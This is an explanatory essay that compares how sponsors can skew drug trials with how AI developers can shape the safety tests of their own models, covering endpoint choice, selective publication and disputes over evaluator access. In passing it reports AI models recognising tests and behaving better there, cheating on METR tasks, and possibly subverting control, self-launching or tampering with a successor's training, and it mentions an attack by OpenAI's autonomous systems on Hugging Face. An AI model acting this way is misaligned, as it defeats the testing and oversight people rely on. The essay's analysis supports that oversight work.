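Studies of a single speciality often report no effect. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio of those percentages is 1.26, almost exactly the Cochrane figure, so the study probably included too few trials to detect the effect. A study needs about 200 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in positive results from 50% to 64%, and few specialities have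 that many.

Trials of biologic drugs, which come from living cells, showed a similar ratio. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) reports positive results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others. When the researchers separated trials that compared the drug with another treatment from trials that used a placebo or no treatment, the gaps narrowed and were no longer statistically significant. The choice of comparison and the smaller number of trials in each group may both explain part of that change.

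*Clinical trials in otology and neurotology* (2025) cites two studies of ear, nose and throat trials that found no link between industry funding and positive findings. There is also some doubt about whether sponsored papers present their results more favorably than other papers do. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which industry-funded papers were only slightly more prone to spin than others, with a ratio of 1.08 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. That result fits poorly with the Cochrane finding on mismatched conclusions, which rests on only six papers.

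The evidence on harms is the weakest of all. Lundh and colleagues describe the harms results of sponsored and independent studies as similar, but the ratio was 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, based on four papers. Sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable safety results, so the finding does not rule out bias. This gap matters most here because a commissioned AI test is usually a search for harm.

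Recent work has not replaced the 2017 figures, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still relies on them. The question still matters because industry funding remains common. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Of these, 68% had industry funding and 47% involved analysts from industry. The results of the industry-funded trials typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers note that this doesn't necessarily prove bias.

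### Is there a comparable figure for AI testing?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of funding on the results of AI tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces where evaluators' money comes from but does not compare the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators.

A first attempt to measure this effect in AI testing would compare scores for the same model from the developer, from evaluators it pays and from evaluators it doesn't. Little data exists for that comparison. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. A gap between two such scores could come from the models or from how people tested them, and a reader often can't tell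 which.

Better labelling would help, but labelling a score as a third party's work shows only who ran the test, not whether they did it for a fee, for free computing or for nothing. Clinical trials could be sorted by funding because most trial reports declare it, but the terms on which outside firms test AI models are often confidential.

Even with full disclosure, the comparison would be harder than in medicine. Two evaluators may have tested different checkpoints of a model or put different effort into elicitation. The effect of scoring choices alone can be larger than any plausible effect of money. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. It also isn't always clear which results favour the developer. A developer presumably wants a high score in mathematics and a low one in building biological weapons, so a bias in its favour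 would push some scores up and others down.

The 75 system cards in the funding study contained about 166 outside evaluations in total, across all subjects and terms. A study would need more than that in each group to detect an effect as large as the Cochrane one.

An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A developer could give several evaluators the same checkpoint and question, pay a random subset of them, and commit in advance to publishing every report. OpenAI already works with some evaluators that refuse fees and others that charge them, but it has given them different things to examine, so we can't learn much about the effect of payment by comparing their findings.

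## Can a sponsor get a favourable result by designing the test?

The sponsor of a drug trial can influence the result without falsifying data, because it usually writes the protocol. It chooses the comparator, the doses, the patients and the length of the trial, and each choice can change which drug performs better. A company that makes these choices to favour its own product can often get the result it wants.

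### How a protocol can favour a drug

The company from the first section, which wants to test a new pill for high blood pressure, can influence the result by choosing what to compare the pill with. Suppose the pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, while an established rival lowers it by 8 points at half dose and 12 at full dose. The new pill will beat the half dose by 2 points but lose to the full dose by 2. If the company compares its pill only with a placebo, the pill will win easily, but doctors won't learn whether to switch their patients from the rival. Testing against too high a dose of the rival can also help the company, because side effects usually get worse with dose and the new pill will look gentler.

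The company could also enrol people in their fifties with no other illnesses, although most of the pill's users will be older and take several other drugs. Some trials begin by giving everyone the drug for a few weeks and dropping the people who can't tolerate it. The main trial will then show fewer side effects than doctors see in practice. A short trial can also miss side effects. Twelve weeks is long enough to show a fall in blood pressure but too short to reveal kidney damage that takes a year to develop.

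*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting randomised trials, asks researchers to describe the funder's role in the design, partly so that readers can judge whether the comparator and the rules for admitting patients were relevant. Of the 192 statin trials in the earlier *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of those disclosed the sponsor's role. Across all 192, the conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of trials and the comparator in 15%. Companies may have tested better drugs or chosen weaker comparators, and most readers could not find out who had chosen the comparator.

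Sponsors also stay closely involved once a trial is running. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined the protocols and papers for 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without the involvement of the sponsor or a contract research organisation. Academic authorship is therefore weak evidence that a trial was run independently of its sponsor.

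It is harder to say how much of the sponsor's advantage comes from design. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, an article on vacuum dressings, lists inappropriate comparators among the features that researchers associate with industry sponsorship. But it found too little data to judge the effect in its own field, where one manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the trials. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 89% of industry-funded trials with a placebo or no comparator had a positive main result, compared with 85% of those with another treatment as the comparator. For trials without industry funding, the figures were 80% and 71%. An easy comparator may help a little, but these gaps are small.

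Oostrom found that trial design explained little of the sponsorship effect, but this doesn't rule out sponsors getting favourable results through design. The finding comes from trials of the same two treatments, so it excludes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak treatment to compare with its own.

Some sponsored trials are also better designed than the alternatives. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* describes many device trials as well designed, with the main measurement at six months and further follow-up. Industry sponsored all of the larger recent trials of electrical stimulation for pain, so without its money there might have been only small trials. However, most trials of invasive pain treatments were not double-blind, and patients' knowledge of which treatment they received can easily affect how much pain they report.

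### The same choices in an AI test

A relative finding in AI testing depends on the comparator. Apollo Research, for example, reached its reassuring verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing the model with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Such comparisons make sense because the scenarios are artificial, so a raw rate of deception means little on its own, and people already have some experience with the older models.

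But how reassuring a relative finding is depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model deceives its users 20% more often than the previous one, and the test can detect only increases of 50% or more. Every model will pass, but after five releases the rate will be about two and a half times the original rate. Also comparing each new model with the same older model would reveal the trend.

A developer chooses which version of the model the evaluator sees, much as the sponsor of a drug trial chooses the patients. With the safeguards on, the evaluator can find out whether an ordinary user would get help with a dangerous request, but may not find out what the model could do for someone who gets around the safeguards. With them off, it can measure what the model is able to do, but not how well the safeguards work. A developer that offers only the version with safeguards can get a reassuring result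 for a model that would be dangerous without them. An early checkpoint may also be weaker than the model the public eventually gets.

The final checkpoint isn't enough either. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the most severe risks come from models a company already uses internally. Such a model might set itself running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs.

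An evaluator needs internal records to examine these risks. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo, lists useful ones, including intermediate checkpoints, transcripts of the model's behaviour in training, reward signals, and evidence of how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices deception halfway through training and trains against it. The final model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive less visibly, and the records could help to show which. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the work.

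Employees can point an evaluator to problems that aren't in the records it asked for. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which will probably discourage employees with complaints about the company.

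Elicitation, along with the time and computing it takes, is the closest equivalent to a drug's dose. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of its attempts. An evaluator that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but over ten attempts the chance of at least one success is about 40%. A criminal can keep trying, so the higher figure is often more relevant. Better tools or instructions might also raise the success rate of each attempt, but an evaluator with only a few days may not have time to build them.

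A developer can also skew a comparison by working harder to draw out its own model's abilities than a competitor's, much as a drug company can skew a trial by underdosing the rival drug. If it spends weeks on its own model and an afternoon on the competitor's, it will probably report a lead in programming or mathematics. When the test is for whether its own model is dangerous, the developer benefits from spending less effort on it.

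### When the sponsor hopes to find nothing

The most important difference between drug trials and AI safety tests is that a weak test can hurt a drug company but help an AI developer. A drug company normally has to show that its drug works. A small or careless trial may miss a real benefit by chance and lose the company its investment, so the company has a reason to test properly. An AI developer usually hopes that a search for dangerous abilities or behaviour will find none, and a small or careless search is less likely to find any.

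Carelessness can help a drug company too, in a non-inferiority trial, where the company tries to show that its product is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The FDA accepts such trials as evidence of effectiveness in certain contexts, including some trials of pain devices. If many patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the groups will look alike, which is what the company wants. But the company still has to rule out a larger difference with statistical confidence, and with twenty patients it would almost certainly fail. An AI evaluator that makes twenty attempts and finds nothing can report that result without meeting any such requirement.

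The search for a drug's rare harms is a closer match. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people may be more than large enough to prove its benefit, yet has only a 39% chance of including a case of liver failure. The company would have to pay for a much larger trial to find the problem, and finding it would not increase sales.

Developers have reasons to want a thorough search. A dangerous model could harm their customers, expose them to lawsuits or damage their own systems, and their safety staff may badly want to know before release. An outside evaluator that never finds anything will also lose credibility. But these benefits are uncertain and may come later, while an unwelcome finding can delay a release immediately.

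### How many runs are enough?

A tester can calculate how many runs are needed for a given chance of seeing a bad behaviour. Let p be the chance that the model shows the behaviour in one run, and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Seen at least once in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs |
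|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 (5%) | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 run in 200 (0.5%) | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 run in 2,000 (0.05%) | 5% | 39% | 99% |

If a model's true failure rate is one in 200, a developer that pays for 100 runs instead of 1,000 raises the chance of a clean result from about 1% to 61%, without anyone hiding a transcript or changing a score.

An evaluator can use the same formula to work out how much to conclude from a clean result. If the true rate were high enough, at least one bad run would almost certainly have turned up. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no bad runs in 100, the upper bound is about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.3%. After a clean result in 1,000 runs, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave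 about 3,000 times a day.

These figures assume that runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a model misbehaves every time in 0.5% of possible scenarios and never in the rest. An evaluator that tries 1,000 different scenarios, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of finding the problem. One that tries ten scenarios a hundred times each also does 1,000 runs, but has only a 5% chance. Real models probably fall between this case and full independence, so a reader needs to know the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

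A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests, and that reasoning about being tested increased during training meant to improve the abilities of o3 and newer models. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. A bad behaviour with a true rate of 0.5% will appear in only 0.05% of test runs, and the chance of catching it in 1,000 runs falls from 99% to 39%. If the model recognises every test, more runs won't help. The upper bound of 3/n applies only to behaviour in tests, which may differ from behaviour in actual use.

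Evaluators have two ways to improve these odds. They can look for scenarios in which misbehaviour is more likely, as a good red team does, although they can't treat the rate they find as the rate in ordinary use. They can also read records of the model's real work inside the company, where fewer cues suggested a test. The developer's cooperation makes it easier to find such scenarios, and evaluators can't get the records without it.

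### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

In December 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI quarrelled in public about how much Apollo would be able to examine. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

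OpenAI adopted almost the same four claims for Apollo's pilot and divided the work into two stages. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, it promised that the first stage would include access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and researchers who could explain the context. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had also warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources.

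Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the agreed claims.

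If Meinke's description is right, the restriction could keep Apollo from assessing most of what it came to assess, however good its work. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether another part did or whether models had attempted subversion while working inside the company. People could then mistake a narrow finding of no evidence for a general clearance.

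More charitably, Chen's word "initial" could mean that OpenAI planned to start small and widen access later. The announcement described stages and promised only "selected" models. METR's first phase at OpenAI openly covers a single training run, so a narrow start isn't proof of bad faith. But the announcement referred to models and checkpoints in the plural, which is hard to reconcile with Meinke's account. Talks were still under way on 5 December, so it was too early to say how much access Apollo would finally get.

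Apollo also has an interest in complaining publicly, because a complaint puts pressure on OpenAI and wider access would make Apollo's reports more valuable. But complaining also put its place in the programme at risk, which counts in favour of its independence. Outsiders can't know how often other evaluators accept a narrow assignment without saying anything.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute over access first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if necessary. This gives Transluce a way to appeal before going public, but the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

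### Good reasons to limit a test

Developers also limit access for security reasons unrelated to hiding bad results. An unreleased model is valuable to competitors and potentially to criminals, and each additional person or computer with access increases the risk of theft. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme on the grounds that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

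Evaluators also have secrets, such as the test questions at issue in the FrontierMath case. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' secrets and explores using cryptography and special hardware to do so. In principle, an evaluator could then test a model without seeing its inner workings or revealing the questions to the developer. This would make security a weaker excuse for limiting the number of runs, but it wouldn't replace interviews with staff or a search through internal records.

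Cost limits how much testing can be done for rare behaviour. Lowering the upper bound on a behaviour's rate to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs in which it never occurs. If each run is a long task that costs $10 in computing, testing one model for one behaviour costs $3 million, not counting the cost of reading transcripts. Embedded assessments also take up the time of engineers who understand the systems. A developer can reasonably refuse to pay for unlimited testing, and an evaluator that doesn't bear the cost may ask for more than is useful.

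The limit that a release date puts on testing time is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A finished model earns nothing before release, and a competitor may release one first, so a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to allow two weeks of testing instead of two months. But the developer also chose the release date and decided when to bring in the evaluator. It could have the evaluator start earlier on intermediate checkpoints, then do a shorter check of the final one. It could also let testing continue after release and commit to restricting the model if the evaluator finds something serious.

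## Can a sponsor get a favourable result by choosing what is measured?

Even a fair and thorough test produces many numbers, and someone has to decide which one counts as the result. In a drug trial, that number is called the primary endpoint, and researchers should name it before they know which measurement will make the drug look good.

### Why the endpoint has to come first

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk that a useless drug will appear to have an effect on any one endpoint. If a trial of such a drug has ten independent endpoints, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Half of false results make the drug look harmful, so the risk of a false result in its favour is 2.5% per endpoint. Across all ten endpoints, the chance of at least one favourable false result is about 22%. A company that picks its endpoint afterwards is therefore about nine times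 as likely to get a false success as one that commits to a single endpoint beforehand.

Real endpoints usually overlap, which lowers the overall risk of a false positive. For example, a patient whose blood pressure falls may also report fewer headaches. Researchers who test all ten endpoints can also require stronger evidence for each. If they accept only a 0.5% risk of a false positive per endpoint, the overall risk returns to about 5%. But readers can check for this correction only if the researchers disclose that there were ten endpoints.

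Even a sponsor that names its endpoint in advance can influence the result by choosing a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Blood pressure is a surrogate because people usually can't feel it and doctors treat it mainly to prevent strokes and heart attacks. Surrogates make trials faster and cheaper. However, a pill could lower blood pressure while damaging the heart in some other way, and a twelve-week trial measuring only blood pressure would record a success.

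A composite endpoint counts several kinds of event together. Suppose that among 1,000 patients on a placebo, 20 die, 30 have a heart attack and 150 go to hospital with chest pain, a total of 200. Among 1,000 patients on the new pill, the figures are 22, 30 and 108, a total of 160. The company can truthfully report a 20% fall in "death, heart attack or hospital admission", although slightly more patients died. Researchers have good reason to use composites, because a trial large enough to measure deaths alone might be unaffordable, but readers need to see the separate counts.

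### Changing the endpoint afterwards

Outcome switching is when a paper presents a different endpoint from the one in the protocol without saying so. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan and colleagues compared protocols submitted to Danish ethics committees with the resulting papers. In more than half of the trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary endpoint. The trial researchers were also more likely to report an endpoint fully if its result was statistically significant. When Chan's team asked them about unreported outcomes, most of those who replied denied that there were any, even where the protocol proved otherwise.

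Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct such changes as they happened. In a project called COMPare, they checked new trials in five leading medical journals against their protocols or registry entries, and found discrepancies in most of them. They sent the journals a correction letter for each misreported trial. The journals published fewer than half of the letters, and some journals published none. In their replies, editors often misunderstood the reporting rules their own journals endorsed, and trial authors often defended the changes.

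Researchers sometimes have good reason to change a clinical trial's main measurement after the trial has begun. A trial may run for years, and in the meantime other researchers may show that the measurement is unreliable. The important questions are whether the researchers made the change before they saw the data and whether they told readers, which is one reason for registries with dated entries.

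Outcome switching probably doesn't explain much of the sponsor's advantage among published drug trials, because the Cochrane review found that sponsored and independent studies were about equally likely to leave out planned outcomes. Independent academics also want publishable results. Switching is therefore a danger whenever somebody wants a particular answer and can choose the endpoint late, as a developer reporting on its own model often can.

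### What counts as the result of an AI test

A developer that releases a model rarely names one decisive measurement in advance. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on twenty benchmarks. Each model will come out ahead on about ten by chance. If the developer publishes only the ten that its own model won, readers will see that model win every comparison, and every published score will be accurate.

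Changing the number of attempts allowed per task can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that one model solves 40% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while a second has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the first model wins by 40% to 20%. With ten attempts, and credit for any success, the second wins by 89% to 40%. Both scoring rules are defensible, since a customer who needs reliable answers should prefer the first and someone worried about a criminal who can keep retrying should prefer the second. But a developer that sees both results before choosing a rule can always choose the one that favours its model.

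Many answers have no single correct form, so somebody has to judge them, and the choice of judge also affects the score. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) examined this problem in companies that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. Their example is Scale AI, which runs a private leaderboard. Such a company has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its customers, but Bansal and Maini considered what would happen if it acted in good faith.

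Researchers trained two copies of the same small model, one on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other on answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both copies' replies to 805 queries. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 39% when Claude was, although nobody had leaked a question or altered a score. The experiment used AI models in place of the human experts whom testing firms employ, so it doesn't show how large the effect is among people. But it does show a plausible way for a model to do well simply because the same company supplied its training data and its judges.

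Safety tests also rely heavily on surrogate measures. It would be unethical to test directly whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so evaluators use written questions about laboratory work or ask experts how useful the model's answers would be. A high score may overstate the danger, since knowing a procedure isn't the same as carrying it out, and a low score may understate it if the questions don't cover the step where most novices get stuck. A developer that picks the surrogate can influence which error is more likely.

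### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer finishing a model usually has several variants, which differ in the last stages of training. Suppose it has ten, each with a true score of 70 on some test. The test has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that about two-thirds of measured scores fall within 2 points of the true score. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the top-scoring variant will look about 3 points better than it is. With a hundred variants, it would look about 5 points better.

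The developer may sincerely believe it has found its best variant. If it tested the winner again, the expected score would be 70. But it has little reason to pay for a second test that will probably lower its score.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could select results this way on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of models by users' votes. The organisers let these developers enter many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In head-to-head comparisons collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories, which suggests that the option was not widely known.

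Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see how much a developer could gain. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have ranked above those four by luck. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, with similar margins of error, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 20 points better than it was.

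That figure is an illustration, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants. Their simulations are less helpful because the paper reports the effect inconsistently, giving about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. The test with identical copies is stronger evidence that selection matters, though it used only one pair.

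Some of the gain from testing variants is real. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model in Chatbot Arena, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap a little, but users may well have preferred the first version, and releasing the version that people prefer is ordinary product development. The ranking becomes misleading when competitors get only one entry each, or when customers can't use the high-scoring version. According to the team, Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version it scored was the one customers could use.

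LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer was welcome to submit more models and that there was no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not use. The second argument is reasonable for users, who can't choose an unreleased model, but it leaves a statistical problem, because a reader who sees one score needs to know whether it was the only one or the best of 27. LMArena could solve this without naming any unreleased model, by printing the number of variants tested or by scoring the chosen one again on new votes.

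Singh and colleagues also asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. They objected to how often the site showed each developer's models. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

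In December 2024, LMArena's organisers published a policy that committed them to showing models at a consistent rate. The researchers believe their complaints partly prompted it, but they continued to see large differences in the rates afterwards. LMArena was more receptive to changing these rates than to publishing private scores.

The critics also have a conflict of interest. Several, including the first author, worked for Cohere, a developer that has models on the leaderboard and would gain from most of the proposed changes. The paper discloses this and lists the models Cohere had entered. Readers can check much of its argument without trusting the authors' motives, because they can calculate for themselves how selecting results affects scores.

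### Choosing the lowest danger score

In a test for danger, a developer would benefit from selecting the lowest score. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking ability. It has ten equally capable variants with a true score of 51, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. If each variant is tested once, each has a 31% chance of scoring below 50, and the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is over 97%. The developer could release that variant without the extra safeguards and accurately report that it scored below 50.

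Chatbot Arena is a contest in which everyone wants a high score, so the findings there don't show that developers select variants this way. A developer would also have to choose its product based on a danger score, when it usually cares more about how useful the model is.

A sponsor is more likely to get a favourable result through repeated repairs. A red team finds that a model answers some forbidden requests, the developer adjusts the safeguards, and the red team tries the same requests again. After several rounds the model refuses all of them. Some of the improvement will apply to other requests, and the purpose of the test was to fix faults. But the final refusal rate on those requests overstates how safe the model is, because the developer kept adjusting the safeguards until the model refused them. An evaluator can correct for this by holding back some requests until the final test.

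The developer usually also sets the threshold above which a score counts as dangerous, and there is seldom much evidence for choosing one number over another. If a model scores 51 and the threshold is 50, raising the threshold to 52 would put the model below it, and so would finding a variant of the test on which the model scored two points lower.

### Was Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

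In 2026, a dispute arose over a threshold for automated research. If AI models greatly speed up the work of building better AI models, abilities could grow faster than safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the safeguards its models need, therefore includes a warning threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' abilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to something else, such as more computing power.

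Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company had replaced simpler definitions with more specific ones. Announcing a change of threshold is different from silent outcome switching, and it is easier to hold a company to a specific definition. But Anthropic still wrote the definition, made the measurements and decided whether its models had crossed the threshold.

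Anthropic did not believe that its research was going twice as fast, although its models now wrote a large majority of the code that went into its products and systems, and research was significantly faster as a result. According to an account of the report carried by Webull, the company rated the overall risk from automated research as low, partly because the threshold for additional safeguards had not been met. It was less confident of this than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. SiliconANGLE also reported the company's loss of confidence, so the public version of the report did disclose the uncertainty.

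METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a fair reason for saying "not yet", but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that, on one leading indicator, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

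In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

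Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out the most useful fact, the estimated acceleration. Accelerations of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet by a factor of 2", but a reader would respond to them very differently. Any threshold can hide such differences when a company reports only which side of it a result falls on. The company also has a stake in the result, because crossing the threshold triggers additional safeguards. A published estimate with a range would have let readers see how close the result was to the threshold.

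The measured acceleration in a company's AI progress depends on what one chooses to measure, so more careful measurement could not have settled the question. If a company's models now gain 20 points a year on some index, they are improving 2.0 times as fast as before if the earlier rate was 10 points a year, but only 1.8 times as fast if it was 11. METR's separate on-site assessment, which covered the period up to October, produced a main estimate of about 1.9 from an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

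Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number in informal polls in October, saying on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is compatible with overall progress only doubling. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally to new discoveries, so output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing. With the same computing, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress would require an even larger speed-up, perhaps tenfold, because AI abilities also depend on the computing used for training and because the easiest discoveries come first. A company could quote the 12-fold figure to impress investors or a figure below two to reassure regulators.

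An earlier review shows that a developer can base a conclusion about risk on a weak measure. In May, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's February report, which relied on a survey of staff about how they used the company's model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are poor at judging such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research.

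In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict on risk but objected to how the company had supported or described it. An outside evaluator that could only agree or disagree with the verdict would have missed these problems.

By early November Anthropic had changed its wording. In the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already met it.

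## Who decides which findings the public sees?

The public learned from METR's review, not from Anthropic's own report, that the company had privately estimated its acceleration at a factor of just under two. Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing that figure. A sponsor with that right can shape the public record even when the test is good and every score accurate. In medicine, researchers have measured how much can go unpublished this way, because the American drug regulator keeps the results of trials that never reached a journal.

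### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to show the FDA its trials, including the ones that failed. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues took 74 trials of twelve antidepressants from the agency's files and looked for journal papers on them.

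| The FDA's verdict | Trials | In print as a success | In print as not a success | Not in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every journal would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed successful. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%.

Publication also inflated the drugs' apparent benefit by about a third. Their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published papers and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published figure implies that about 66% of patients taking a drug would do better than the average patient on a placebo, compared with about 62% for the FDA's figure. All twelve drugs still beat the placebo when Turner's team pooled the FDA's data.

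Turner's team could not tell who was responsible for the 22 failed trials that went unpublished. The company may never have written a paper, or a journal may have rejected it as uninteresting. Journals are harder to blame for the eleven trials that were published as successes, because the researchers and their sponsors wrote those papers.

In 2022 Turner's team repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had again judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those were published. Of the other 15, seven were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's, two were published as successes and six weren't published. The published papers exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, about half as much as in the earlier study. Four drugs are a small sample, but reporting had clearly improved, although more than half of the unsuccessful trials were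 still either unpublished or reported as successes.

### Conclusions that are rosier than the data

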